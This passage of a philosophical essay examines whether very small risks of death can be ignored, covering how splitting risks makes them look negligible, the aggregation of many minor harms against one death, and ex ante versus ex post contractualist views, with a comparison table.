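Suppose a chemical gives each of 100 million people a 1 in 10 million risk of death, and they live in 10,000 towns of 10,000 people. Each town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death, which its council might consider negligible. Across the country, about ten people are likely to die. If every council applies the principle that negligible risks can be ignored, together they will ignore all of these deaths. A national government that applied the same principle to the whole population would not ignore them, because at least one death is almost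 certain.

The same trick works on one person's risk. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 from a chemical is well above regulators' usual cut-off, but spread over 80 years it is about 1 in 290 million a day. If the chemical can cause 200 kinds of cancer with equal probability, the lifetime risk of each is 1 in 2 million. Whoever chooses the unit can make the risk look small enough to ignore, much as a provider can under the EU's AI Act.

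### Grouping by decision or policy

A defender of the principle could reply that a decision-maker should add up all the risk from a single decision. A government that licenses a chemical nationwide would have to count deaths in all 10,000 towns, from every kind of cancer, over the whole period of exposure. This fits ordinary ideas of responsibility and rules out the crudest ways of hiding a risk by splitting it up.

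But people can divide decisions too. The government could issue a separate licence for each town, or license 1,000 chemicals one at a time, each with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. Someone exposed to all 1,000 chemicals would have a risk of about 1 in 1,000. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, therefore recommends that the definition of a negligible risk take account of multiple sources. Grouping by policy would help if licensing all these chemicals counted as one policy, but a government could just as easily describe it as 1,000 policies.

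Grouping risks by decision also makes the answer depend on how an industry is organised. Suppose a product gives each of a million customers a 1 in a billion risk of death, and companies may ignore the risk from any decision with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. A single company that serves all the customers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, so it must consider the risk. If 1,000 companies serve 1,000 customers each, each company has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone, so they may all ignore the risk. The same rule would excuse the harmless torturers, because each makes his own decision.

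Mumpower therefore recommends judging cut-offs against the whole portfolio of risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson agree that this is the only acceptable way to apply the principle, but argue that nobody can do it. To judge one new chemical, a regulator would have to predict its effects on present and future people, and the effects of other chemicals that might follow.

That is a strong objection to ignoring small risks, but a weaker one to setting limits on them. Aviation regulators set limits without predicting every accident. They chose a total acceptable risk for the whole aircraft and divided it among about 100 failure conditions. If engineers had split the same dangers into 1,000 conditions, each condition's limit would have been a tenth as large, and the total would have stayed the same. The number of conditions was a guess, but a bad guess changes the total by a known factor. Ignoring every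 risk below a fixed cut-off puts no limit on the total.

*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice. Requiring good evidence before ignoring a risk would not solve the grouping problem, because all 10,000 councils could know the exact risk from the chemical and still ignore it.

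Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. A particular lottery ticket winning is very unlikely but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. This approach might prevent people from dividing a risk into parts small enough to ignore, if an event is only as abnormal as the most normal way it could happen. But abnormal events also add up. If brakes fail abnormally once in 10 million trips, 10 billion trips will produce about 1,000 failures. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against Smith's theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

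Lundgren and Stefánsson give a simpler objection to treating a small risk as zero. They imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of giving a child cancer. If the committee ignores that chance, it has no reason to prefer the safer paint. It could use the risk as a tie-breaker, but would still have to choose the more dangerous paint if that one were a cent cheaper.

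### One death against a billion headaches

Rejecting the de minimis principle doesn't settle how to weigh harms to different people. The simplest method is to add up everyone's expected benefits and subtract everyone's expected harms. Hansson calls this "collectivist risk-weighing" and says it is standard in conventional risk analysis. Ford used it in its memo on fuel leaks.

Dougherty describes a case that makes many people doubt this method. You can either save Jones's life on one island or cure a billion people's headaches on another. Suppose a headache is as bad as losing one minute of life, and Jones would live another 40 years if saved. The headaches add up to about 1,900 years of lost life, so someone who simply adds would let Jones die.

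T. M. Scanlon rejects that kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, which Dougherty cites, a worker in a television studio has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. The worker has a very strong complaint against being left there, and the viewers can't combine their weak individual complaints about missing the football into a stronger one.

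The difficulty is that people accept tiny risks of death for small benefits all the time. Dougherty's examples include driving a friend to the airport and serving raw fish. He shows the problem with an imaginary poison that causes a headache and then death. One antidote always saves the patient but leaves the headache. Another also cures the headache but has a 1 in a billion chance of failing completely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

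1. You may give one patient the riskier antidote, because the chance of failure is so small.
2. Each patient's risk is independent of the others', so you may give it to any number of patients.
3. If you treat enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in a billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a certain result, it is also wrong to make that result nearly certain.
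5. Therefore, you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

The conclusion contradicts the view that you must save Jones. Dougherty doesn't say which belief to give up. The philosopher Alastair Norcross had used a similar argument in 1998 to conclude that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Lazar considers the same conflict in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, while *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* argues that the beliefs are compatible.

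### Each person's prospects or the certain victim

One way to keep both beliefs is to judge an action by each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call an ex ante view. A 1 in a billion chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 1.3 seconds of life, much less than the minute each patient gains by avoiding a headache. Every patient therefore has reason to want the riskier antidote. Jones has no such reason to want you to cure other people's headaches, because he would certainly die.

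On an ex post view, we judge a policy by what will eventually happen to people. If the policy is almost certain to kill someone, that person's complaint counts at full strength, even though nobody knows yet who it will be. On the strictest version, curing headaches can't justify the riskier antidote once enough people will receive it.

The two views can agree about a risky policy. In the poorest countries, RotaShield would have killed some infants but improved each infant's chance of survival, so the ex ante view would favour it. An ex post view could also allow it, because the infants who would die of rotavirus without the vaccine would have as strong a complaint as the infants killed by it.

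*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge policies by actual outcomes (the ex post view), most public policy is hard to justify, since almost any large project will kill somebody. But if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen adds that ex ante views give too much weight to information about who the victims are. Suppose a headache medicine will kill one person in a million, and a cheap test could identify that person. Before the test, everyone may have reason to want the medicine, but afterwards one person has an overwhelming objection to receiving it. If the makers skipped the test, an ex ante view might excuse the death, even though the makers could easily have prevented it. Suikkanen's own proposal counts both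 the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

Rüger mainly criticizes Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), rejecting its ex ante theory and its argument for giving priority to identified people. Rüger prefers an amended ex post view.

The dispute also affects whom to protect. Suppose a health service can either remove a 10% risk of death for 1,000 people or a 1 in 10,000 risk for 10 million. The first choice would save 100 lives and the second 1,000. Someone who compares people one at a time would help the smaller group, because each person in it faces a much higher risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that an ex ante view matches common intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

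In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. Someone who denies that any number of headaches could outweigh a death can still accept this, because a larger number of deaths can outweigh a smaller one without any trivial harms being counted.

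### Where the theories agree

The table compares an expected-total view, an ex ante view that requires every person's prospects to improve, and a strict ex post view. As before, a headache counts as losing one minute of life and a death as losing 40 years. If a billion people each face a 1 in 100 million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is ten.

| Is it permissible to | Expected total | Ex ante | Strict ex post |
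|---|---|---|---|
| cure a billion people's headaches by giving each of them a 1 in 100 million risk of death? | Yes | Yes | No |
| cure a billion people's headaches instead of saving Jones? | Yes | No | No |
| cure a billion people's headaches by giving a billion other people that risk? | Yes | No | No |
| give a billion people that risk for no benefit? | No | No | No |

van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, considers what to do when it is unclear which moral theory is right. He rejects simply following one's favourite theory, and also rejects ignoring the uncertainty. He recommends a more deliberative approach that tries to make judgements about principles and cases fit together.

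None of the three theories in the table treats a risk as zero because it is small. Under all three, it is wrong to take a pointless risk, and by the same reasoning it would be wrong to leave a risk in place when somebody could remove it without giving anything up. All three also allow people to skip investigating a remote danger to one person when the time would be better spent on something else.

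Different moral views require different numbers to judge whether a very small risk can be ignored. An expected-total view requires the expected harm and benefit to everyone. An ex ante view requires each person's combined risk from all their exposures and what they gain, but not how many other people face the same risk. A strict ex post view requires an estimate of whether anyone will be seriously harmed, so the number of people exposed matters even if each person's risk is tiny.
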